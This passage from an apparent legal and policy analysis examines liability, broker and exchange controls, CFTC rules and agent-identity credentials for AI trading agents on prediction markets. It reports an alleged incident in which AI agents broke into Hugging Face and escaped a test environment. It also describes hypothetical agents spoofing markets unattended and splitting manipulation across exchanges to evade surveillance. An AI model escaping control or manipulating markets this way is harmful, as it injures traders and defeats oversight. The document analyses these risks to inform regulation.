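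Courts have long doubted whether software is a product, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app. The trader would still face the objection that product liability doesn't cover purely financial loss. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for trading losses.

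Unlike a stranger, an owner whose AI agent lost money has a contract with the seller. If the seller promised a limit of 500 event contracts and the software bought 5,000, the owner can sue for breach of that promise, subject to any cap on damages.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A pending case may show how willing courts are to find that a company should have foreseen what its AI agents did. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face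 told it.

The allegation about earlier incidents is probably the most important for foreseeability. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. Incidents before July would have warned OpenAI much as a message from Kalshi warns an owner, but later ones cannot show what OpenAI knew at the time.

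OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That may help OpenAI argue that it was no less careful than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. California's AB 316 may also prevent OpenAI from blaming the AI agents' autonomy.

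The suit is an imperfect test case for trading agents. OpenAI was running the AI agents itself, so it was in the position of an owner as well as a developer. A closer parallel in trading would be a seller testing its own AI agent on a live exchange. California is also suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence or product liability. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a public nuisance case about lead paint, a California appeals court looked for evidence that the defendants actually knew of the hazard. The judge could therefore decide the nuisance claim on what OpenAI knew, without ruling on whether it is enough that a company should have known.

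Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to the public includes claims for negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### Proposals to make developers liable

Congress could settle the question without waiting for these cases. The most far-reaching proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), emphasises safety rules for the most capable AI models and does not mention this liability.

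Such a rule could give the trader in the Senate example a claim even though nobody intended the false bids. Cline's "upstream scienter", by contrast, still depends on human fault at the design stage. The draft would need to clarify whether a bid shown to the whole market is an action "against" the trader who responds to it, and whether a purely financial loss counts. Because the draft concerns frontier models, it might not cover a small trading program trained at home. Even if Congress passed it immediately, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which means mid-2028 at the earliest.

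Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would help outsiders harmed by an AI agent to sue its developer, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The proposed AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let federal and state attorneys general sue alongside private claimants, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. A model state bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability, under which a claimant can collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Claimants would usually pursue the model company, because it has the most money.

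### The case against developer liability

The main objection to holding developers liable is that they cannot see how customers use their models. A model company may receive a request to "place a bid for 20,000 at $0.40" and another to cancel it a minute later. An honest market maker might send the same two requests. The company does not know what the order book looked like or what the owner's other accounts were doing, and it cannot ask the exchange. If the customer downloaded the model, the company does not even see the requests.

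This is a strong argument against making model companies pay for every manipulative trade. It is weaker when the company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can then look for repeated patterns and cut off the customer. It does not help a custom programmer who heard the plan in a meeting.

Holding developers or sellers liable could also push trading towards tools that no company is accountable for. If the large model companies blocked trading to protect themselves, an owner could run a free model on a rented foreign server, out of reach of a CFTC subpoena. An injured trader would then have nobody with money to sue except the owner. Nobody knows how many owners would make that effort. Most customers of an app like Public's probably would not, but someone planning to manipulate a market has good reason to.

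Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would address this concern by giving AI developers a conditional shield from lawsuits in return for disclosing information about their models' training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). For trading, this bargain would be worthwhile only if the disclosures included what investigators need, such as the reward settings and any tests in which the model spoofed. The shield should also end when the developer learns that a particular customer's AI agent is manipulating a market, because the developer can no longer claim that it could not see the manipulation.

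## What brokers and exchanges must control and detect

Brokers and exchanges see much more of an owner's trading than a model company does. A broker sees every order a customer sends through it, including cancelled ones, and an exchange sees everyone's orders on its market. Federal rules require both to block some orders before they execute and to look for abuse afterwards. However, brokers are responsible for most of the checks on individual customers, and an AI agent that uses a direct member's account has no broker to carry them out.

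### Checks at the broker

The first check on an order is a risk limit. Regulation 1.73, which began as the CFTC's *Clearing Member Risk Management* (2011), requires a broker that belongs to a clearing house to set limits for each customer account, based on position size, order size, margin or similar factors. The broker must use software to screen orders that customers send electronically. Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook also requires the broker to have automated pre-trade controls and keep customers within Kalshi's position limits (Rule 3.6), and to make sure the customer has deposited the full stake before it sends the order (Rule 5.5).

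The deposit rule would stop some spoofing. In the Senate vote example, the AI agent raised its bids for 20,000 contracts to $0.45, which would have cost $9,000 if they had all traded. A customer with $2,000 at a broker could not post those bids, but a richer customer could. A cap of 5,000 contracts per order would not help, since the AI agent could send four orders of 5,000. The broker would have to apply the cap to the total of the customer's open orders.

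Regulation 1.11 requires a broker to have a written risk management programme with automated controls against erroneous orders, and procedures for supervising and testing automated trading programs. It grew out of the CFTC's *Enhancing Protections Afforded Customers and Customer Funds Held by Futures Commission Merchants* (2012), which followed the collapse of two brokers, MF Global and Peregrine, with customers' money missing.

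The regulation does not specify whose programs it covers. If it covers only the broker's own software, it does not apply to a customer's AI agent. If it covers any program that trades through the broker, the broker would have to inspect a language model that even the customer cannot inspect. A sensible broker would at least test its own side of the connection, for example by checking that its systems cut off an AI agent that sends the same order 40 times.

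Regulation 166.3 requires brokers to supervise diligently how their employees and legal agents handle customers' accounts. A customer's AI agent is neither, so the broker does not have to supervise its choices, only the staff who receive warnings about it. In 2016 Advantage Futures, a Chicago broker, and two of its executives agreed to pay $1.5 million in a CFTC case. The CFTC found that three exchanges had raised concerns about possible spoofing in one customer's account and that the firm had not responded adequately.

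The same duty can make a broker responsible for failing to prepare its software for unusual market conditions. When oil futures fell below zero in April 2020, Interactive Brokers' trading system could not handle negative prices, although the exchange had warned that they were possible. The CFTC treated this as a failure to supervise and ordered the broker to pay a $1.75 million penalty and about $82.6 million in restitution. A broker risks a similar case if it invites customers to connect AI agents without testing what happens when one malfunctions.

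If the broker supplies the AI agent, Regulation 166.2 also applies. It requires that, before each trade, the customer has either specified the contract and the exact amount or given the broker written authority to trade at the broker's discretion. A plan like the ones Public's customers approve could meet the first condition if it states both the contract and the exact amount. For an instruction like "trade the Fed contracts and be careful", the broker would need the written authority.

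### Whether Rule 3.6 allows a customer's AI agent

Kalshi's Rule 3.6 also requires that, when a customer is an individual, the broker have policies restricting use of its order-entry system "to that individual FCM Customer". Read strictly, this excludes software as well as other people, so a broker that issued API keys for AI agents would break the rule.

A looser reading is more plausible. The rule lets a company authorise several individuals to enter orders, and each person's code must accompany every order they enter. This suggests that Kalshi mainly wants to know which human is behind an order. If an AI agent is a tool, an order it sends from the customer's own computer still comes from the customer. The strict reading would also ban even the simplest trading script. Kalshi also went ahead with Public's product, in which software places orders under rules the customer has already approved.

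The looser reading does not help if another company runs the AI agent and holds the customer's key, because individual customers, unlike companies, cannot authorise anyone else to enter orders. The broker should therefore forbid customers from sharing their keys. It should also ask Kalshi to approve a policy that expressly mentions AI agents, because the rule requires only that policies be "acceptable to Kalshi".

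### What the exchange must control

The CEA sets 23 core principles for exchanges. Core principle 3 forbids an exchange to list a contract that is readily susceptible to manipulation, so it applies before anyone can place an order. In September 2026 the CFTC warned exchanges that contracts on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event carry heightened manipulation risks. Exchanges must address these risks before listing, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. That warning covers the earlier example of an AI agent that pays a podcast guest to say "recession".

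Once a contract is trading, three regulations known as the electronic trading risk principles apply. An exchange must:

1. have rules for traders that prevent, detect and mitigate market disruptions and system anomalies caused by electronic trading;
2. put every electronic order through its own pre-trade risk controls, for the same purpose; and
3. promptly notify CFTC staff of any significant disruption.

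Kalshi's cap on how many orders a direct member may send per second is a control of this kind. It would stop an AI agent stuck in a loop but not the Senate bids, which require only a handful of orders spread over several minutes.

The exchange must also store identifying information about trades under core principle 10, so that investigators can use it as evidence. CFTC regulations extend this audit trail to changed and cancelled orders. Under Rule 5.4, Kalshi records each order's direction, price and size, and its time to the thousandth of a second. It may also log the internet addresses from which direct members visit its website. The audit trail can therefore show which account posted the 20,000 bids and when, but the rule does not list a field for the software that chose them.

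Core principles 4 and 12 require an exchange to monitor trading in real time, be able to reconstruct it afterwards, and protect the market from abusive practices "committed by any party". Its surveillance software must process each day's orders and trades within 24 hours. In the speech appended to Selig's testimony, enforcement director David Miller cited core principles 3, 4 and 12 and called the exchanges "a critical line of defense". These three principles apply whether a human or an AI agent placed the order, and regardless of what anyone intended.

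### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

In November 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, short for "automated trading", which would have regulated algorithmic traders directly. The proposal covered orders for which a computer decided any significant element, such as the contract, timing, price or size. That definition would include almost every order an AI agent places.

Registered firms that traded by algorithm would have had to test their algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time, limit the size, price and frequency of orders, and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Traders who used algorithms for their own accounts and reached an exchange without going through a broker would have had to register with the CFTC. Taken literally, that requirement would have covered an amateur who connected a script to Kalshi, had Kalshi existed then. Exchanges would also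 have had to offer tools that stop a trader's orders from matching each other, which would prevent accidental trades between two AI agents with the same owner.

The most disputed part would have required firms to keep a history of their source code and give it to the CFTC or the Department of Justice on request, like any other business record. Trading firms objected that their code was their most valuable secret and that it could leak from a government computer. Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo argued that the agency should need a subpoena, which the firm could challenge in court. Supporters replied that investigators could not explain an algorithm's orders without seeing its code.

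In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise. It would get the code only by subpoena or after a vote of the Commission, and the rule would apply only to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day. Giancarlo still opposed the proposal and did not finish it after he became chairman in 2017. Under his successor, Heath Tarbert, the agency withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 as too prescriptive and adopted the electronic trading risk principles in its place that December. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz dissented. The principles let each exchange choose its own controls, and they impose no duties directly on traders.

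Regulation AT would have been a poor fit for today's AI agents. Its threshold counted completed trades, so the AI agent in the Senate example, which bought and sold only 2,000 contracts, would have fallen far below it. Source code also reveals little about a learned strategy. The duty to test software before use and monitor it afterwards would have been more useful. If that duty had applied to an owner whose AI agent spoofed unattended for a month, the CFTC could have penalised the owner for failing to monitor the agent, without proving recklessness.

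### Orders that no broker checks

Direct members can bypass most of the checks described so far.

| Check | Broker's customer | Direct member |
|---|---|---|
| Enough money for the order | Broker checks before sending it | Kalshi checks when the order matches |
| Risk limits for the account | Broker sets them and screens orders | No broker to set them |
| Number of orders per second | Exchange's controls, plus any the broker adds | Kalshi's cap |
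| Supervision of staff who handle the account | Regulation 166.3 | No broker's staff |

The timing of an exchange's balance checks could matter for spoofing. Under Rule 5.3, Kalshi checks a direct member's balance when another trader's order matches the member's, and cancels the member's order if the balance is too low. As the rule is worded, an AI agent with $100 could display a bid worth $9,000. If someone tried to sell to it, Kalshi would cancel the bid, which helps a spoofer because a spoofer doesn't want the bid filled. Kalshi's software may well check balances earlier, but the rule should require it to.

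A company that trades directly must at least name a responsible human, its authorised trader. Rule 3.7 requires this person to be able to withdraw any order sent under their code if Kalshi asks, and to ensure that the trading complies with the rules. An authorised trader who lets an AI agent use the code therefore needs a way to stop it, even at night. The rule does not apply to individuals who trade for themselves.

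The SEC's market access rule closes a similar gap for shares by making a stockbroker responsible for every order sent through its connection. The CFTC's nearest equivalent, Regulation 38.607, requires exchanges to give brokers tools for limiting customers who connect directly, so it has no effect where there is no broker.

The CFTC has known about the problem for years. Goldsmith Romero (2023), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero on Rushed Rulemaking*, said it had been a mistake to approve two clearing houses for direct retail trading, one of them owned by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before its bankruptcy. She objected that direct trading removed the brokers, to whom the CFTC's customer protection and anti-money-laundering rules apply. The proposal she dissented from, *Protection of Clearing Member Funds Held by Derivatives Clearing Organizations* (CFTC,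 2024), dealt with traders' money rather than their orders.

By December 2025, acting chairman Caroline Pham had described an "exponential increase" in direct clearing for retail traders, according to Mondo Visione. In a request for comment that month, the staff acknowledged "a gap for responsibilities usually taken on by the FCM", or broker, and noted that clearing houses had to perform only some of them (CFTC, 2025). Orrick (2026) reports that the staff asked whether clearing houses should take on all of a broker's duties or have an affiliated broker.

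### The December 2026 proposal

The CFTC chose a version of the second option in the proposal it announced on 3 December 2026. According to Cryptured's *CFTC proposes rules for direct retail derivatives clearing* (2026), retail traders could still be members of the clearing house, but they would have to trade through a designated broker or introducing broker, a registered firm that takes orders but does not hold customers' money. That firm would handle the application and explain the risks before the first trade. The clearing house would still hold direct members' money, and would need enough of it to cover the maximum loss on every position. It could not lend to them.

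This would put a registered firm between the AI agent and the exchange, but it might not subject the agent's orders to a risk limit. Regulation 1.73 applies to accounts that a broker carries at the clearing house, and under the proposal the trader would still be the clearing member. An introducing broker might therefore check the customer's identity but have no duty to screen the AI agent's orders. Regulation 166.3 would apply because it covers accounts that a firm introduces, but it concerns how the firm's own people handle them. The CFTC could fix this in the final rule by requiring the designated firm to screen orders.

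The proposal also covers marketing and incentive programmes. According to Tupikova, it would make exchanges liable for third parties' marketing, which could include an influencer paid by an exchange to promote AI agents that "earn while you sleep". If an incentive programme pays traders for volume, an AI agent told to collect as many rewards as possible may trade with its owner's other account if that is the cheapest way to earn them.

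Selig described the rules as a response to growing retail activity and said they should not burden firms unnecessarily, according to CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026). Comments are due 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, in early February 2027, and the final rule may differ from the proposal.

### What surveillance catches

Kalshi said in February 2026 that it had opened about 200 investigations over the previous year and that more than a dozen had become active cases. Those figures indicate its workload but not how many violations it missed. An exchange could test how much spoofing its software misses by adding simulated examples to a copy of a day's orders and counting how many the software flags.

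In March 2026 Kalshi announced measures to block forbidden trades in advance and a button for users to report suspected violations, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Prediction market Kalshi reveals new insider trading rules*. For example, blocking can stop a candidate from trading on their own election if Kalshi knows the account is theirs, but not an AI agent that uses the candidate's secrets to trade in a friend's account.

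The CFTC also uses AI to find suspects. According to Ars Technica's *The US is betting on AI to catch insider trading* (2026), Selig said in an interview that the agency feeds trading data into AI tools to help decide where to investigate and when to subpoena a trader. The article describes the agency as short-staffed and looking in particular for Americans who use offshore markets.

Such tools produce many false alarms even when they are accurate, because most traders are honest. Suppose 100 of an exchange's 100,000 accounts spoof, and the software catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 95 spoofers and 999 honest traders, so fewer than one in ten flagged accounts spoofed. Many of the false alarms would probably involve market makers. Flags are a good way to choose which accounts a person should examine, but a flag alone is weak evidence against an AI agent's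 owner.

### What a single exchange cannot see

An AI agent can spread a manipulative strategy across several exchanges. For example, it might post its 20,000 false bids on Kalshi but sell its 2,000 contracts on Polymarket US, where other traders have raised their prices to match. Kalshi would see only an account that cancelled some bids and gained nothing, and Polymarket US would see only an ordinary sale, so only someone with both sets of records could recognise the spoofing.

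Kalshi's Rule 3.4 requires traders to keep records of their activity in related markets and to answer requests for information within 15 days, but Kalshi has to suspect something before it requests them. The CFTC can combine records from all the exchanges it licenses. From late 2027, the trader-identity files will make it easier for the CFTC to match names, but offshore markets do not send it these files.

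Many similar AI agents can also cause trouble that can't be detected from any single account. If 500 customers of the same software each bid for 40 contracts, and their AI agents all cancel after reading the same headline, bids for 20,000 contracts appear and vanish together. To other traders, this looks the same as the Senate example. Monitoring software that checks one account at a time would find only small, ordinary orders, while software that groups accounts by behaviour may flag a conspiracy among people who have never met. The exchange could pause trading in either case, but before accusing anyone it would have to find out whether the AI agents meant to trade when they placed the bids, or whether their seller had built in the cancellations.

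Cline proposes requiring exchanges to share data with each other and look for signs of automation, such as microsecond order patterns and inhumanly consistent timing. Traders above a set volume would also have to report how their AI was trained and what goal it pursued.

Data sharing is the most useful of these measures because it directly addresses the two-exchange example. The timing test would mostly find professional market makers and would miss a language-model agent that takes several seconds to choose each order. The reporting duty would revive the argument over Regulation AT, because a learned strategy's goal and training method are as valuable to its owner as source code is to the author of a fixed algorithm.

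### What the CFTC has said about AI

No CFTC rule on exchanges or brokers mentions AI agents. The December 2024 staff advisory covers AI that regulated firms use themselves, for example to detect abusive trading, assess risks or answer customers, but not AI agents that customers connect from outside. Under the advisory, an exchange that uses AI to review its alerts is still responsible for what the AI misses.

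Staff Letter 26-08, a March 2026 advisory on prediction markets, addresses which contracts are too easy to manipulate. The question, as Cline quotes it, is whether an outcome is broad enough that no "single actor" could manipulate the settlement value without material cost or a substantial risk of detection. Cline objects that many AI agents with similar training could together distort a price that none of them could move alone.

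That is true of prices, but the passage concerns the settlement value, which depends on the event. A thousand AI agents that buy Yes contracts can raise the apparent chance of a rate cut to 80% without making the Federal Reserve any more likely to cut rates. Cline's objection is much stronger for contracts that settle on a traded price, such as the price of bitcoin at noon, because the agents can also trade bitcoin.

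In March, the CFTC also asked the public whether prediction markets make it harder for exchanges to meet their surveillance duties. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the June proposal took up only some of the topics from that consultation and concentrated on which contracts exchanges may list. Changes to Part 38, the regulations that implement the core principles, were expected to follow, according to *CFTC Rethinks Rulebook for Prediction Market Era*. Selig told Congress in April that he was upgrading the agency's surveillance tools. His October request for comments on AI agents in finance has not yet led to a proposed rule.

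### When a broker or exchange is itself liable

A broker can be liable for poor supervision even if its customer broke no law. The CFTC has to show that the broker's system of supervision was inadequate or that its staff did not follow it diligently. It does not have to prove intent, so this case is easier to make than one against the owner of an AI agent that unexpectedly learned to spoof. To hold the broker liable for the spoofing itself, the agency would have to meet the stricter test for aiding and abetting.

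If an exchange fails to enforce its rules, the CFTC can order it to comply, fine it, or suspend or revoke its licence. Revoking the licence of an exchange with millions of customers would be drastic, so orders and fines are more likely. Miller promised to pursue firms that wilfully break the rules on money laundering and customer identity, and said the agency would not prioritise technical violations. So the agency would probably give little attention to a missing control on AI agents until it caused visible damage or the exchange had ignored repeated warnings.

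Section 22(b) of the Commodity Exchange Act lets traders sue an exchange for losses caused by its failure to enforce its rules, but they must prove that the exchange acted in bad faith. In *Sam Wong & Son v. New York Mercantile Exchange* (1984), the federal appeals court in New York explained that a trader can show bad faith by proving that the exchange acted mainly from self-interest or another motive unrelated to regulation.

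The trader who lost $120 in the Senate example would therefore lose a case against Kalshi if Kalshi's software had simply missed the false bids, but would have a real claim if Kalshi's staff had recognised the spoofing and let the AI agent keep trading because its owner paid a lot in fees. Even then, the trade would stand, because under Rule 5.4 a contract remains valid even if Kalshi has violated the core principles.

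## Giving AI agents a traceable identity

An exchange's records show which account posted a false bid, but they may not show which software generated it. An agent identifier is a code or credential that would supply this information by marking an order as coming from a particular AI agent and linking that agent to a responsible person. Futures exchanges already use codes that do part of this, and researchers, standards bodies and payment firms have proposed ways to do the rest. No CFTC-licensed exchange appears to have adopted any of these proposals.

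### What an agent identifier would have to do

Suppose an owner runs two AI agents through one Kalshi account. One trades weather contracts and the other trades contracts on the Federal Reserve. On Thursday, Kalshi's staff notice large bids from the account that keep disappearing. A useful identifier would:

1. name the person responsible for the AI agent, so that Kalshi knows whom to contact;
2. show what that person has allowed the AI agent to do, such as trade only weather contracts;
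3. keep working after someone copies the software or the developer updates it; and
4. let the owner or Kalshi stop one AI agent without closing the whole account.

The exchange account already identifies the owner, provided the identity checks worked, and cancelling an API key cuts off any software using it. An identifier would therefore be most useful for recording what the AI agent is allowed to do and which version of it was running.

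### The codes that markets already use

Kalshi's Rule 3.7 requires a company that trades directly to send its authorised trader's code with every order. The code belongs to a human, so it shows who is in charge but not whether that person or a program chose the order. Rule 3.6 requires brokers to attach a code for each customer. Neither rule provides a code for an individual's AI agent.

The rulebook of Polymarket US (2026) binds each participant's "authorized users and responsible agents". These "agents" are almost certainly people rather than software, because only someone who can agree to a rulebook can be bound by it.

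CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, goes further. Every electronic order there carries an operator ID and a separate field marking the order as manual or automated. The ID belongs to the person who entered a manual order, or to the person or team running the system that placed an automated one. An investigator can therefore find the automated orders immediately, but still has to ask the firm which model or strategy produced them.

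A legal entity identifier is a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organisation and links to a public record of its name, address and parent companies. Kalshi can require a broker's company customers to have one. Private individuals generally cannot get one.

The European Union's rule comes closest to an agent identifier. Since 2018, order records at EU trading venues have had one field identifying the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another identifying the person or algorithm that carried it out. Each algorithm's identifier must be unique to a set of code or a trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently.

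| Code | What it identifies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi's authorised trader code | A human who trades for a company | Software, and individuals' own accounts |
| CME's operator ID and automation flag | The person or team running a system | The model, its version and its permissions |
| Legal entity identifier | A company | Humans and software |
| EU algorithm code | The algorithm behind a firm's decision | A customer's own algorithm |

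The last gap is serious for AI agents. The EU fields cover only decisions made within the trading venue's member firm. If a customer's AI agent chooses a trade and a broker passes it on, the decision was the customer's, so the record identifies the customer and not the AI agent. An owner can also change a language-model agent's trading completely by rewriting one sentence of its instructions, but the rule is based on the assumption that a strategy changes when somebody changes the code.

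### Identifiers for particular AI systems

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested attaching identifiers to an AI agent's outputs to link its actions to its user, its developer and its deployer (the company that runs it). *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea in more detail, comparing an AI system's ID to a Boeing 747's tail number, which identifies that particular plane and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

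The ID has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string for one "instance", which is roughly one user's continuous session with an AI system. The attributes are all the information attached to that string, such as safety documents, past incidents and links to related instances.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines uniqueness mathematically. An attribute is an identifier within a given domain only if every AI agent x there has a value v(x), and v(x₁) ≠ v(x₂) for any two different AI agents. A model's name fails this test because thousands of owners may use the same model. The paper calls such attributes partial identifiers. They can narrow a search but cannot show whose AI agent placed an order.

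Chan and colleagues build their identifier from a system code and an instance code, such as "weathertrader-4:8831". This makes it possible to track changes:

- If the developer replaces the underlying model, the system code changes.
- If someone trains the model further, the new version gets its own system code and a link to the old one.
- If the owner saves a session and reloads it the next day, the identifier stays the same, because the earlier history still affects what the AI agent does.
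- If one session splits into two, each branch gets a new identifier with a link to the original.

An ID is useful only if the exchange can trust it. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks. Someone could alter the ID on its way to the exchange, forge an ID in a reputable developer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different AI agent. Encrypted connections prevent the first attack, and digital signatures prevent the second. Preventing the third requires tying the ID cryptographically to each message the AI agent sends.

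The paper recommends limited experiments, not a universal requirement. It suggests that services handling financial transactions could accept fewer requests from AI systems without IDs, but should not shut them out. The scheme is still a research proposal. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs would help people respond to incidents and act against the particular AI agent causing harm. On event-contract exchanges, this would matter most if an AI agent traded on several of them. Kalshi can cancel a key it issued, but that would not stop the same agent from trading on Polymarket US.

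### A chain from the owner to the AI agent

An ID for the software does not show what its owner has authorised it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by extending two protocols that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give an app limited access to an account, for example to read a calendar. OpenID Connect lets a person log in to one website with an identity held by another company, known as the identity provider.

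The proposal uses three tokens, which are small digitally signed files.

1. The owner logs in with the identity provider, which issues a user ID token containing information about the owner.
2. The owner registers the AI agent with the provider. An agent-ID token describes the AI agent and can include its unique identifier, capabilities and known limitations.
3. The owner signs a delegation token that authorises the AI agent to act. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by including a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It also sets out the AI agent's permissions, when they expire and where to check whether the owner has revoked them.
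4. The AI agent presents the tokens to a service, which verifies them before granting access.

The delegation token is the new part. An exchange could use it to confirm that an identified person had knowingly given this AI agent its permissions.

Those permissions need to be precise. South and colleagues consider instructions in ordinary language too ambiguous to enforce by themselves, and a language model may misread them or be manipulated into ignoring them. They recommend that a language model translate the owner's wishes into formal rules for the owner to check and approve. Ordinary software then enforces the rules, so an AI agent that malfunctions or is hijacked cannot override them. The weak point is that the owner may approve a faulty translation, and the software would then enforce the wrong rules.

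The same information could go into a verifiable credential, a signed file that the holder can present without going through a central identity provider each time. The holder can also reveal only selected facts, so an owner could prove they are over 18 without giving a date of birth. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens, and verifiable credentials would need an equivalent that works at scale. South and colleagues expect many systems to combine the two.

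OAuth and OpenID Connect are used across the internet, but the three-token chain is still a proposal. South was lead editor of a follow-up white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), on current standards and unsolved problems. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is continuing the work with Consumer Reports in a project called Loyal Agents.

### The NIST project and its gap

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, is working on how to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to link AI agents to specific users, limit their access and log their actions. They asked for comments by 2 April 2026.

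The initial project covers AI agents that companies run on their own systems. It excludes "external agents from untrusted sources", although later stages could cover AI agents that individuals use. To an exchange, a retail customer's AI agent is external and untrusted. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, explains why such cases are harder. The company receiving the request does not control the agent's identity, and it may not be able to tell the agent from a human if the customer has shared a password.

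In September, NIST completed related guidelines on protecting login and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). They cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens securely (Jadhav, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a second blog post by Booth (2026), covered design principles in October. NIST plans further publications for the AI agent project.

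Meanwhile, companies are already selling products for managing AI agents. Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reports that the identity company Okta released a service in April for managing companies' AI agents, but that nobody had ratified a single standard by mid-2026. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia added controls over agents' identity and authority to a new safety platform in September.

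An exchange doesn't need to wait for a common standard. Kalshi issues its own API keys and receives every order sent with them, so it could design a credential for its own market now. A common standard becomes necessary only when several exchanges need to recognise the same AI agent. Even then, governance may be a bigger obstacle than technology. In its response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) blamed many of the risks on "failures of trust governance", such as manual key registration and weak ways to revoke keys.

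### "Know Your Agent" schemes and blockchain registries

Payment firms have moved faster because online shops need to tell a customer's AI agent from a malicious bot. Identity companies such as Skyfire and Trulioo call the checks for this "Know Your Agent", after "know your customer".

In October 2025 Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with the internet company Cloudflare. An approved AI agent signs its requests to a shop, and the shop checks the signature against a public key. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers AI agents and gives them payment tokens to use in place of the customer's card number. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase. It has the customer sign a "mandate". If the customer will be absent when the AI agent buys, the mandate records in advance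 what the agent may buy and on what conditions.

Of these schemes, Google's advance mandate is the closest to what an owner needs on an exchange. But the schemes deal with purchases, where the shop can usually refund a mistake. An event contract has another trader on the other side, who may have sold the position again within seconds, so an exchange has to enforce the limits before the trade.

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, published in August 2025 by contributors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. It went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026. It has three public registries. The identity registry gives each AI agent a numbered token that points to a file describing its services. The other two record user feedback and the results of third-party checks.

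Anyone can register an AI agent under ERC-8004 without giving a legal name, and the owner can transfer the agent's token to someone else. The registry can therefore show that the same agent acted on Monday and Friday, but not who is responsible for it or whether the same person controlled it on both days. Positive feedback is also weak evidence, because one person can use many wallets to praise their own agent. The standard could help investigators follow an agent on offshore markets that use cryptocurrency wallets. It would add little on Kalshi, which already knows who its account holders are.

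### A credential for trading weather contracts

Suppose an owner wants an AI agent to trade weather contracts and spend no more than $500 a day. Using the design by South and colleagues, the owner could give it a credential with these contents:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The owner's verified Kalshi account |
| AI agent | weathertrader-4:8831, with its developer and model version |
| Permitted contracts | Those in Kalshi's weather category |
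| Daily limit | $500 of purchases, including fees and unfilled bids |
| Valid | Today, from 8 a.m. until midnight |
| AI agent's public key | Used to check its signature on each order |
| Revocation | Where Kalshi checks whether the owner has cancelled the credential |
| Owner's signature | Covers all of the above |

The entry for permitted contracts has to refer to a list that Kalshi maintains. If the owner wrote only "weather", the AI agent might treat contracts on the price of heating oil as permitted.

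By noon, the AI agent has bought contracts for $390 and has an unfilled bid worth $40, so it has $70 left. It now tries to buy 200 Yes contracts, at $0.40 each, on snow in Chicago. Kalshi's system would:

1. check that the AI agent signed the order with the key that matches its credential;
2. check the owner's signature and confirm that the credential belongs to this account;
3. confirm that the credential has not expired and that the owner has not revoked it;
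4. confirm that the Chicago contract is in the weather category;
5. add the order's cost of $80 to the $430 already committed; and
6. reject the order, because the total of $510 exceeds the limit.

The AI agent tries again with 175 contracts, which cost $70 before fees. With a small fee, it would have to buy slightly fewer. Kalshi accepts the reduced order and stores the identifier with it.

A limit in dollars is more useful than one in contracts, because 500 contracts can cost $5 or $495. It also suits fractional trading. Kalshi's *Fractional Shares* (2026) describes a change that has let traders in some markets buy hundredths of a contract since January. Before that, a trader with $5 could buy only eight contracts at $0.60 each, for $4.80.

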